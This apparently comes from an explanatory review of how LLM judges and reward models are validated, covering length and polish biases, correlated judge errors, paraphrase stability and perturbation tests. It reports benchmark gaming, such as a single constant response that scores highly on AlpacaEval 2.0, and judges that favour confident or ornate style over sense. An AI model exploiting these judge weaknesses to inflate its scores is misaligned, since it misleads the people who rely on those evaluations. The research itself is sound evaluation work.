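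The cue is reversed in *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of longer writing in which the worse responses are more often short. Many of the better responses came from proprietary models, and most of the worse ones came from smaller models. The paper cautions that the length difference does not necessarily mean that its labels favour wordiness. This is fair, since stronger models' responses may be longer because they contain more substance. A reward model that favoured longer responses would still have an advantage on this benchmark that it would not have on RewardBench, although its ability to judge quality would be the same on both.

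### When annotators follow the cue

So far the labels have been correct. But most reference labels are human judgements, and people can be swayed by the same properties that sway a judge. Suppose the annotators of the 200 arguments go by polish on 60% of items and by soundness on the other 40%. On the 180 arguments where polish and soundness match, both give the same label. On the other 20, the annotators' labels follow polish in 12 cases and soundness in 8.

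The surface judge matches 192 of these labels, or 96%. A content judge that is never wrong about soundness matches 188, or 94%. The content judge scores lower because its 12 correct verdicts on the mislabelled arguments count as errors.

More generally, let *m* be the share of arguments on which polish matches soundness, and *p* the share on which annotators go by polish. The surface judge's lead over a perfect content judge is:

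(1 − *m*)(2*p* − 1)

With *m* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.6, the surface judge leads by 0.1 × 0.2, or two percentage points. It leads whenever annotators go by polish more than half the time. Real content judges make mistakes, so they fall behind even when annotators go by polish less often than that. The content judge that errs on one argument in ten would match only about 85% of these labels, and it would trail the surface judge even if annotators went by polish on only a few items.

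Hiring more annotators of the same kind makes the labels follow polish more often. If three of them label each argument, and each independently has a 60% chance of judging by polish, the majority label follows polish on about 65% of the mismatched arguments. This figure rises towards 100% with more annotators, because a majority vote removes errors that differ from person to person but strengthens a tendency that most annotators share.

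Validation power is slightly below zero here, because a new annotator of the same kind would match the existing labels on about 95% of the arguments, while polish alone matches them on 96%. That is a warning sign, but it does not show whether the annotators were swayed by polish or judged soundness in a collection where the sound arguments happened to be polished.

Chen and colleagues expected the human votes in MT-Bench, which came from people who had read the responses, to be harder to predict from surface form than labels set by how the pairs were built. In paired mode, the human votes were instead the easiest to predict. They suggest that either their account of what makes labels predictable is incomplete or people's preferences between open-ended answers are largely preferences about length, but they say they cannot tell which.

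Whether a preference for longer answers spoils the labels depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. Length should affect its verdict if it is measuring which answer people like better, but the preference contaminates the labels if it is measuring which answer is more accurate. The same votes are often used for both purposes, and a judge validated on them will look equally good for either.

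There is some direct evidence that people and judges share these cues. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a language model compares chatbots' answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) explains that the benchmark did not at first control for length or style because people had shown similar biases on the same data. Once developers began competing on the benchmark, they could exploit those biases in the judge to a degree that would probably not have worked on people. The maintainers' notes in Tatsu Lab's *alpaca-eval* warn that automatic evaluators may favour style over factual accuracy.

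### Ranking systems and judging answers

Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* cites as support for the benchmark that its judge often agrees with human annotations and that its ranking of systems correlates closely with another ranking. Matching a ground-truth ranking is a much weaker test of the judge than matching human annotations, because a ranking depends only on each system's average score.

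Suppose five systems write sound arguments 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. Each system's arguments are polished as often as they are sound, but within any one system, polish and soundness are unrelated. A judge that considers only polish ranks the five systems perfectly, with a rank correlation of 1. But it correctly classifies individual arguments as sound or unsound only 62% of the time on average, and 50% of the time for the weakest system. It can't pick out the sound arguments of any one system, which a reward model has to do when it selects among a system's outputs.

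AlpacaEval 2.0 gives each system 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one from a baseline model. A system's win rate is the average probability that GPT-4 Turbo prefers its response. The baseline model's own win rate is 50%, but it fell to 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues asked the model to be concise and rose to 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible.

They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three terms:

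*P*(judge prefers the system) = logistic(system + length difference + instruction)

The first term stands for the system's general quality, the second for how much longer its response is than the baseline's, and the third for how hard the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero estimates what the win rate would be if both responses were equally long. After this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Like the adjustment for polish described earlier, this method corrects only for the correlates that someone has included.

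Dubois and colleagues then compared the ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where the public votes between answers from two anonymous chatbots. Across 38 systems, the correction raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that length had influenced the judge more than the voters, since removing a preference they fully shared should have lowered the correlation. The evidence for a real difference is modest (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues also treat the Arena as an imperfect standard, because its voters may give surface features more weight than qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy.

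A rank correlation also depends on which systems it includes, because it is easier to rank very good systems above very bad ones than to order a group of similar ones. LMSYS (2024), the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, reported a correlation of 0.908 for the length-controlled score across 20 leading models. It was introducing a rival benchmark, for which it reported 0.941, but one would expect a lower correlation from a narrower group anyway.

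Researchers nevertheless use the 0.98 correlation to support much finer comparisons. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (Lu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) cites it when presenting AlpacaEval 2.0 as a test of new training methods. One of the paper's methods raised the uncorrected win rate against GPT-4 from 11.23% to 13.21%, each with a standard error of about one point. A correlation across 38 very different systems is little evidence that a two-point gap between two versions of the same model reflects better answers.

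In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same response to every instruction in AlpacaEval 2.0 and obtained a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. The 38 systems behind the correlation all tried to answer the instructions, so their scores could not show how the judge would score a response that ignored them.

Development of AlpacaEval appears to have stopped soon afterwards. A March 2025 record on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists the last change to its code as 27 December 2024. Beam's *tatsu-lab/alpaca_eval*, an undated profile on another tracking site, lists the project as stale, with the last change a year earlier.

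## Do agreement between raters and stability under paraphrase rule out a shared correlate?

Surface judges agree perfectly with each other and with themselves. They therefore pass both agreement checks, even though researchers can run these checks without reference labels and so avoid the problem of labels that surface form can predict.

### Agreement corrected for chance

The general formula for Cohen's kappa is:

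κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its overall mix of verdicts but assigned them at random. If both raters call 90% of arguments sound, *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, made this correction for 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgements on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, raw agreement with the human votes was about 85%, while kappa was about 0.48. The gap between the two measures was 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge.

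Correcting for chance does not by itself explain the gap between 85% agreement and a kappa of 0.48. Norman and colleagues put *p*ₑ, the agreement expected by chance, at about one third, because a vote can go to either response or be a tie. With that value, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The 85% and the 0.48 probably cover different comparisons, because the raw agreement excludes comparisons that people called ties and the kappa seems to include them. If so, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to agreement on about 65% of all comparisons, and much of the gap comes from ties.

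No version of kappa can detect a shared cue, because *p*ₑ depends only on how often each rater gives each verdict. The two surface judges each mark half of all arguments sound, so their *p*ₑ is 0.5. They agree on every argument, so their kappa is 1. It would still be 1 in a collection where polish was unrelated to soundness. The correction removes only the agreement expected between unrelated verdicts. Verdicts that depend on the same polish are related, so the extra agreement this produces still raises kappa.

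The audit's measurements suggest that length is not a shared cue, but there is reason to doubt them. For all 21 judges, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two responses was below 0.011, which is hard to reconcile with the human votes. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reports that annotators chose the longer response in roughly 70% of the MT-Bench comparisons it used. A judge that matched 85% of such votes would have to choose the longer response at least 55% of the time, even if length had no effect on it. Some correlation with length would therefore be normal. Norman and colleagues also warn against generalising from one rubric and one measure of length.

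### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between raters supports a verdict when their errors are independent given the object. This means that among sound arguments, one rater's mistake does not help predict whether another rater makes one, and the same holds among unsound arguments. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters err independently and each is right more often than not, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

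The content judges meet this condition. Each calls 90% of sound arguments and 10% of unsound ones sound, so a verdict of "sound" multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by 9. If a second content judge agrees, the combined factor is 81, and with a third it is 729. A surface judge's first verdict of "sound" also multiplies the odds by 9, because polish is nine times as common among sound arguments as among unsound ones. A second surface judge adds nothing, because it always gives the same verdict as the first.

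The same kind of ratio can compare two hypotheses about the judges. Suppose a pair of judges agrees on 20 arguments in a row. Two surface judges would be certain to do so. Two content judges agree on 82% of arguments, so the probability of 20 agreements is 0.82²⁰, or about 0.019. The agreement therefore favours, by about 53 to 1, the hypothesis that the judges share a cue.

Real surface judges would sometimes misread polish. If each misread it 2% of the time, a pair would agree on about 96% of arguments. Agreement on 95 of 100 arguments would then favour the shared cue by about 1,700 to 1, and agreement on 82 would favour the content judges by more than a million to one.

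These ratios depend on the assumption that content judges err 10% of the time. If content judges never erred, they would also agree on everything, and perfect agreement would favour neither hypothesis. But soundness is usually harder to assess than polish or length, so near-perfect agreement on a difficult question is a reason to check whether the judges are answering an easier one.

It helps to compare the judges' agreement with their accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on an existing measure that does this, called error consistency. It has the same form as kappa, but the expected agreement comes from the two judges' accuracies, *a*₁ and *a*₂:

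expected agreement = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)

Two judges that are each right 90% of the time would agree with probability 0.82 if their errors were independent. The content judges agree exactly that often, so their error consistency is 0, while the surface judges' is 1. Cohen's kappa is 0.64 for the content judges and 1 for the surface judges, which on its own would look like good agreement in one case and perfect agreement in the other. Error consistency shows that the surface judges make all their mistakes on the same items. But calculating it requires reference labels, so any faults in those labels affect it.

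### Shared errors in practice

Language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with one third for random choices. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

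These shared errors distort evaluation. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grading model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found a similar effect when nine judges marked free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

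Developers often combine several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families on 1,000 natural language inference items, each with labels from 100 people. The majority human label counted as correct. To express how much independent information the panel contained, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

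effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with equally correlated errors could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of these verdicts were wrong. Kohli estimates that independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of such items. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the number of effective votes (2.17), and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. The judges' shared errors therefore survived rewording, so stability under paraphrase would not have exposed them.

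Some items are harder than others, which would make judges err together even if they shared no cue. Kohli allowed for this by estimating each judge's error rates separately for items on which people disagreed a little, moderately, or a lot. Independent judges with those error rates would still have reached about 94% accuracy as a panel. But this adjustment would miss any items that are hard for language models but don't divide people.

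Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in newer models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and their average accuracy on 400 pairs from RewardBench 2 was 92%. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judgements from weaker open models, which were right on only 63% of the pairs, had an error correlation of 0.18.

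Errors in the labels could account for much of the correlation between the strong judges. If 4% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently misjudges 4% of pairs, each judge will appear to be about 92% accurate. Their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.46, because accurate judges tend to disagree with the same wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random, which barely changed the correlation. But they report this test for the weaker judges, which made so many mistakes that a few wrong labels would make little difference.

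Strong and weak judges had few errors in common, so adding five weaker judges to a panel of six strong ones raised its effective votes from 1.88 to 3.83. The accuracy of its majority verdict rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three judges from different companies still did better on their own, at 93.3%, because adding independent judges helps little when they are much less accurate.

A correlation between judges' errors does not show what caused them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language-model judges and another kind of judge, called a decision model, agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. It gives several possible reasons, including overly literal reading, unstated conventions among the human raters, similar training, and a reluctance to award top marks, but its data could not distinguish between them. Only some of these reasons involve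 a surface cue. A panel that reads instructions too literally, for example, may still respond to the object.

Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that in one simple model no quantity of scores could settle the question. The scores that a panel gives to an item are:

*x* = *uq* + *vc*

Here *q* is the item's quality and *c* is an irrelevant property such as polish. The lists *u* and *v* give the strength of each judge's response to quality and polish, respectively. Quality and polish vary independently and to the same extent, and the two patterns of response are equally strong but unrelated. Exchanging *u* and *v* would leave the distribution of scores exactly the same, even though every judge would then respond to polish as it had responded to quality, and vice versa. The scores therefore show that two properties vary, but not which one is quality. Real data may be less symmetrical,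 and reference labels or knowledge of the judges can help identify quality. Shin and Sala get the missing information by editing the irrelevant property and recording how each judge's score changes.

### Stability without sensitivity

A judge that always answers "sound" is as stable as the thermometer fixed at one reading, and a balanced set of labels would expose it just as easily. But real judges can have a partial version of this fault.

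Norman and colleagues found two highly repeatable judges that were strongly affected by the order of the responses. They measured position bias by showing each pair in both orders and calculating how far the first response's win rate was from 0.5. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 and a position bias of 0.192, so the first response won either about 69% or about 31% of the time. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 0.988 and 0.125. A judge that always picked the first response would have perfect test-retest reliability and the largest possible position bias.

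High repeatability also depends partly on settings. Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature zero, where a model picks its most probable output instead of sampling from several. Earlier work they cite found that judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature zero, but as few as 70% at temperature one. Lowering the temperature can make verdicts more repeatable, but it does not change what the model responds to in the text.

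The invariance and sensitivity rates separate stability from responsiveness. If *J*(*x*) is the judge's verdict on an item *x*, and *Tx* is the same item after an edit *T*, Chen and colleagues define them as:

*S* = Pr[*J*(*x*) = *J*(*Tx*)], for irrelevant edits

*R* = Pr[*J*(*x*) ≠ *J*(*Tx*)], for relevant edits

Both rates are probabilities for a randomly drawn item and edit. Four simple judges are enough to prove that neither rate limits the other, without the random verdicts that Chen and colleagues used. Suppose each relevant edit reverses only an argument's soundness, and each irrelevant edit reverses only its polish.

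| The judge says "sound" when | *S* | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0 |
| The argument is sound | 1 | 1 |
| The argument is polished | 0 | 0 |
| The argument is both sound and polished, or neither | 0 | 1 |

Any other combination is a mixture of these. A judge could choose its rule according to the topic of the argument, which neither kind of edit changes. To get an *S* of 0.9 and an *R* of 0.3, it could always say "sound" on 63% of arguments, go by soundness on 27%, go by polish on 7%, and use the rule in the last row on the remaining 3%. Its verdict would stay the same after irrelevant edits on 63% + 27% = 90% of arguments and change after relevant edits on 27% + 3% = 30%. Chen and colleagues measured a similar combination in practice, with an *S* of 0.945 and an *R* of 0.319. Making a judge more consistent, for instance by rewriting its rubric, therefore doesn't necessarily make it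 more sensitive.

The last row of the table also shows why a high *R* is not enough. That judge changes its verdict after every relevant edit, but half the time in the wrong direction, because it calls unsound arguments in rough prose "sound". It also changes its verdict after every irrelevant edit. Chen and colleagues therefore interpret *R* only for judges whose *S* is high enough. Averaging the two rates would give 0.5 to both the judge in the last row and the judge that always says "sound", which would hide the difference between them.

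### Rewording the instruction

A paraphrase test can reword either the item or the instruction to the judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues reworded the instruction. They gave 25 judges 880 items from datasets with human labels, each under two instructions meant to call for the same decision. For example, a judge had to decide whether a statement was "factually correct" under one instruction and whether the same statement was "accurate" under the other. They scored each judge by the share of items on which it gave the same decision both times.

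Judges can disagree with themselves even under identical instructions, so Bellibatlu and colleagues also repeated each instruction word for word and measured the drop in agreement from that baseline. Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five. The loss was 5.7 points for judging whether statements were true, 4.5 for choosing the response people preferred, and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale, since the loss fell to 7.4 points when they reduced the ratings to high and low.

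The test can therefore detect a judge whose verdicts depend on the wording of the request, but not one that relies on a correlate within the item, because the item doesn't change. The surface judge would get a perfect score. So would a judge whose verdict on each item was wrong but the same under both instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues say this is intentional, because they treat accuracy as a separate question. On the coherence task, a judge that always answered "4" would be perfectly stable and right on 34.8% of items, compared with 45.2% for the most accurate of the 25 judges.

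An earlier version of the benchmark always placed the correct response first, so a judge could get perfect accuracy and stability by answering "A" every time. Most judges did get a perfect stability score on those items, but nobody could tell from that score whether they had compared the responses. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version, and the new one shows each pair in both orders.

Even subtracting a judge's ordinary inconsistency can mislead. A judge that often contradicts itself under identical instructions has less agreement left to lose when the wording changes, so it can seem less sensitive to wording. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through agent software instead of calling it directly, its agreement on coherence under reworded instructions fell from 79% to 56%. Its agreement under identical instructions fell further, from nearly 100% to 68%, so the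 measured loss from rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4. The researchers therefore do not interpret results for judges that repeat fewer than 90% of their own verdicts on a task.

### Consistency as a test for truth

Consistency can involve more than repetition. If a statement is true, its negation is false, so someone who knows the answer to a question should accept exactly one of the two. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) uses this property to look for what a language model knows without giving it any labels. The method takes a question, forms one version that answers yes and another that answers no, and records the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing each version. It then trains a probe, a small classifier, to turn those numbers into a probability that each version is true. The training penalises inconsistency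 with the term:

[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A second term penalises probabilities near 0.5, since the probe could otherwise assign 0.5 to everything. The method's premise is that few features in a language model other than truth are likely to be this consistent.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the same condition. Suppose a probe accepts "yes" and rejects "no" as answers to geography questions, and does the reverse for all others. The penalty is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 for a geography question and [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 for any other. The probe is completely confident and never accepts both a statement and its negation, but its answer depends only on whether the question is about geography.

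The proof does not establish which consistent feature the training will find, and truth might still be the easiest to find. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, and they report settings in which the probes predicted some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. Their result concerns probes, but the same reasoning applies to a judge that a developer selects or trains for consistency. Many rules would produce consistent judgments, so the developer needs some other reason to think the judge follows the right one.

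### What instability shows

Inconsistency is much stronger evidence than consistency. If a judge gives opposite verdicts on the same item, or before and after an edit that doesn't change the correct verdict, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. The rate of such reversals therefore sets a lower limit on the judge's error rate, even without labels. Half of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested for consistency reversed their verdict on about 9% or more of MT-Bench pairs when the order of the responses changed. If one response in each of those reversed pairs was better, at least about 4.5% of those judges' verdicts were wrong.

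The inference requires that the correct verdict stayed the same. Two instructions that seem equivalent may set slightly different standards, and a careful judge might then be right to answer them differently. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked their instructions for matching answer options and reversed meanings, but had no one independently confirm that the two instructions in each of the 40 pairs called for the same judgement.

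Reliability also limits how valid a judge can be. In classical test theory, a test's reliability is the correlation between its results on two occasions. If the random errors on those occasions are independent, the test's correlation with any property cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. The content judge repeats its verdict on 82% of arguments, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.64. Its correlation with soundness therefore cannot exceed √0.64 = 0.80, which is the value it achieves. It can do better only by becoming more reliable, as it does with a majority vote over three readings.

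The surface judge's reliability is 1, so under this limit its correlation with soundness could be perfect. Its actual correlation is also 0.80. In a collection where polish and soundness were unrelated, its correlation with soundness would be zero and its reliability would still be 1.

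## What happens to verdicts when the object itself is changed?

When an editor reversed only the soundness of the arguments, the surface judge never changed its verdict and the content judge usually did. Researchers have made comparable edits to mathematics problems, scientific claims, research papers and patient records. Most real evaluators responded more than the surface judge and less than the content judge, and how much they responded depended heavily on what the researchers changed.

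### Deleting a question and changing it

Reward models often help solve mathematics problems by scoring several solutions written by a language model, and the system submits the highest-scoring one. The object is whether a solution correctly answers the question, so the reward model should need to see both. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) deleted the question from the reward model's input and left the solutions unchanged. In another test, they paired the solutions with a different question.

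The table gives the percentage of problems for which the chosen solution was correct, averaged over four problem sets. The two Skywork reward models chose among 16 solutions from a strong mathematics model, and the two Llama reward models chose among 8 solutions from a much weaker general model.

| Reward model | No selection | With the question | Question deleted | Question replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
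| Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7 billion | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, trained on final outcomes | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, trained on individual steps | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The drop from 66.5% to 66.1% is weak evidence that the question hardly matters, because the system already got 64.4% without any selection. The smaller Skywork model added only 2.1 points with the question and 1.7 without it, and a difference this small may be noise. On one of the four sets, accuracy was slightly higher without the question (86.0%) than with it (85.4%). The Llama models had more room to help. The first added 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 without it, so the question did make a difference, although most of the gain remained without it.

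Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is internally coherent. However, the solution may itself contain most of the question. Suppose a school buys 12 boxes of 8 pens and gives away 20, and the question is how many pens are left. A typical solution would be that 12 boxes of 8 pens make 96 pens, and giving away 20 leaves 76. A reader can work out the question from this, and can see that a solution with 12 × 8 = 86 is wrong. The reader needs the question only to catch a solution based on a misreading, such as one that starts with 15 boxes. If most wrong solutions contain a visible slip in the working, a reward model that checks the working carefully will lose little accuracy when the question is removed. Xu and colleagues did not measure how much of each question the solutions restated.

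The hypothesis-only classifiers had less information to work with, because a hypothesis seldom restates its premise. Deleting the question from a mathematics problem removes much less information than deleting the premise from a premise-hypothesis pair.

Replacing the question reduced performance far more than deleting it in three of the four cases. A reward model that ignored the question would have been unaffected by either change. A fully responsive reward model should lose all its advantage when the question is replaced, because none of the solutions answers the new question. They all deserve low scores, so the choice between them becomes arbitrary. Both Llama models did about as badly as this predicts. The smaller Skywork model kept about half its small gain, so it may have kept giving higher scores to well-worked solutions to a different question.

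Xu and colleagues also replaced the numbers in each question with random ones. Their plots show that scores moved more than they did after deleting the question, and most on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They treat this as further evidence that reward models respond to consistency. But changing the numbers makes a correct solution wrong, so its score should move. Checking that a solution is consistent with the question is a large part of checking that it is correct.

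The plots don't separate solutions that were originally right from solutions that were already wrong, which should have kept their low scores. They also don't rule out that a reward model reacts to the new numbers merely by checking whether the numbers in the solution also appear in the question. An edit that changed "gives away 20" to "buys 20 more" would make the old solution wrong while leaving every number in place, so a reward model that only matched numbers would miss the error.

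### Overstated claims

Deleting a question leaves an incomplete item, which evaluators rarely see. Chen and colleagues instead made small edits that kept the sentences natural. Their criterion was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They started with sentences that claimed only what the evidence supported and had a language model overstate them in one of two ways. A scope edit makes the claim cover more cases, for example by changing where a method may improve performance from "in this basin" to "in all basins". A strength edit makes the claim more definite without adding cases, for example by saying that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance.

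The edits had to preserve the facts and register and keep the length within 10% of the original. After three people confirmed the direction of the edits, 246 relevant edits remained. Another 96 irrelevant edits changed only the formatting, register or clause order.

Seven language-model judges graded the sentences on a scale. Chen and colleagues turned the grades into verdicts by choosing a cut-off for each judge that kept its verdict the same after at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of irrelevant edits (*S* = 0.945) and changed it after 31.9% of relevant ones (*R* = 0.319), so they missed about two thirds of the overstatements. They still changed their verdicts almost six times as often after relevant edits as after irrelevant ones, which shows that they responded to something in the relevant edits.

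*R* varied widely across the seven judges, from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the judges were small or low-cost models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Nemotron 3 Nano and Mistral Small 3.2, so the average is weak evidence about the strongest models. Some of the spread comes from the cut-offs. Llama 4 Scout and GLM-4.7 Flash had the two lowest sensitivity rates but also the highest invariance rates, at 0.979. GLM-4.7 Flash used so few distinct grades that it had only two usable cut-offs. With finer grades, a less strict cut-off might have raised its *R* while keeping its *S* above 0.90.

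Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same grade only 41% of the time when it graded the same sentence again. Random changes of grade could have inflated its *R*, but they would also have changed its verdicts after irrelevant edits, and those verdicts changed in only about 8% of cases. Most of its response to the relevant edits therefore seems genuine.

| Edit | Type | Share of verdicts that changed | Median change in length |
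|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 0.445 | 3.2% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | Scope | 0.445 | 8.8% |
| Single observation stated as a general fact | Scope | 0.358 | 4.8% |
| Wider population | Scope | 0.299 | 7.0% |
| Condition removed | Strength | 0.379 | 13.0% |
| Intensifier added | Strength | 0.235 | 4.3% |
| Hedge removed | Strength | 0.210 | 4.2% |

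Judges noticed scope edits more often than strength edits, with average rates of 0.383 and 0.262. The size of the edits does not explain the difference, since the smallest ones, to quantifiers, were among the most noticed. Sentence length does not explain it either, because judges gave slightly higher grades to longer sentences and scope edits usually made a sentence longer, which should have made those edits harder to notice.

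Before the experiment, Chen and colleagues predicted a gap of 0.33 and said they would treat a gap below 0.10 as a refutation. They found a gap of 0.121, with an uncertainty range of 0.052 to 0.189. All seven judges showed a gap in the same direction, but Llama 4 Scout's was only 0.003.

The types of edit within each group may be more informative than the averages. Chen and colleagues had expected judges to miss strength edits because removing a hedge or a condition leaves no word to notice. That explanation fits the removed hedges but not the removed conditions, which judges noticed more often than two of the four scope edits. It also does not fit the added intensifiers, which judges mostly missed even though the words were visible. The two least noticed edits both make a sentence sound more certain. If judges treat a confident tone as a sign of quality, that preference would make them less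 likely to notice the overstatement. The experiment did not test this, but Chen and colleagues found that a grouping made after the results, with a separate class for edits to markers of certainty and degree, explained more of the variation than scope and strength did (50% against 40%).

The low sensitivity may be less damaging than it looks, because the people who confirmed the edits saw both versions of a sentence side by side, whereas the judges graded each sentence on its own. A judge might give the edited sentence a slightly lower grade, but not one low enough to cross the cut-off and change the verdict. Nobody measured how often people would have changed their verdicts if they had also graded one sentence at a time.

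Seeing the two versions together did not seem to help much, however. While preparing the edits, Chen and colleagues had another language model compare each pair and judge whether the edited sentence claimed more than the original. It judged that 24.1% of scope edits and 8.8% of strength edits did. People had not checked the direction of these edits, so some of its negative answers may have been right. In an earlier version of the pipeline, a similar check rejected all 12 strength edits in a batch. In its notes, the model described each change but treated it as unimportant. It had detected the edits but applied a laxer standard for overstatement, which clearer instructions might correct.

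Two other claims in the paper go beyond its evidence. The result about prompting models to be accurate rests on a predicted fall of 0.09 in scope overstatement and a predicted rise of 0.14 in strength overstatement, neither of which was measured. According to the conclusion, the researchers tested whether combining several judgements improves sensitivity, but an appendix lists those tests as not yet run.

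### More style and less sense

Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, started with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera, then produced increasingly far-fetched versions with bodily references, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon. He asked OpenAI's models to rate the literary quality of the texts out of ten. The most extreme versions were close to meaningless, with phrases such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, consistently rated this kind of nonsense above the plain text, even with their reasoning features switched on. Other researchers had not yet reviewed the experiment when an AFP report, The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm*, described it in March 2026.

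If literary quality requires that a text make sense, the edits made the text worse while strengthening the usual correlates of quality, such as rare words and dense imagery, and the ratings rose with them. But nobody had established what the correct ratings were. The original sentences are dull, and a reader of experimental poetry might prefer the strange ones. The edits also changed vocabulary, rhythm, imagery and meaning together, so the result cannot show which of these raised the ratings. The AFP report gives no average scores, so it is hard to tell whether the effect was large.

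Another of Heilig's tests avoids the question of taste. He added nonsense to an argument and asked the models to evaluate the argument. The nonsense contributed nothing to the reasoning, so it should not have affected the verdict, but it sometimes raised the models' assessment and sometimes lowered it. This failure of invariance shows that style can influence a verdict on an argument, though the argument itself may still influence the verdict.

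Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed that GPT models labelled some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that someone at OpenAI had modified the models to recognise the test. The phrases might also have entered the training data with the rest of his published work. In either case, a model that recognises a phrase may still overrate new nonsense in the same style.

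Henry Shevlin, a philosopher of AI at Cambridge who took no part in the research, told AFP that he was not sure people are very different, and that almost all forms of intelligence have biases and blind spots. The AFP report mentions no comparison with human readers, so the experiment does not settle whether people share the weakness. If they do, the models are no worse than human judges in this respect. But the models' ratings still follow style at the expense of sense, and comparing them with those people's ratings would not reveal this.

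Shevlin also pointed out that academic journals now use language models to review submissions, and that people could exploit this sort of weakness where there is little human oversight.

### Faulty reasoning in whole papers

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, tested systems that write such reviews. They took 133 papers accepted at leading conferences on AI and language processing and used GPT-4o-mini to damage the link between the results and the claims. Some edits overstated a finding, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause. Others added an unsupported result to a conclusion, such as a claim that a method which had improved accuracy by 5% also achieved a 7% improvement. A third kind weakened a result but left the conclusion unchanged. One of these edits lowered a consistency score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807.

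This produced 391 faulty versions. For comparison, Dycke and Gurevych made 540 neutral versions that kept the content but switched between active and passive voice or between American and British spelling, introduced small language mistakes, or rearranged the layout. The neutral edits changed slightly more text on average than the faulty ones, so a review system could not distinguish the two groups by the amount of editing.

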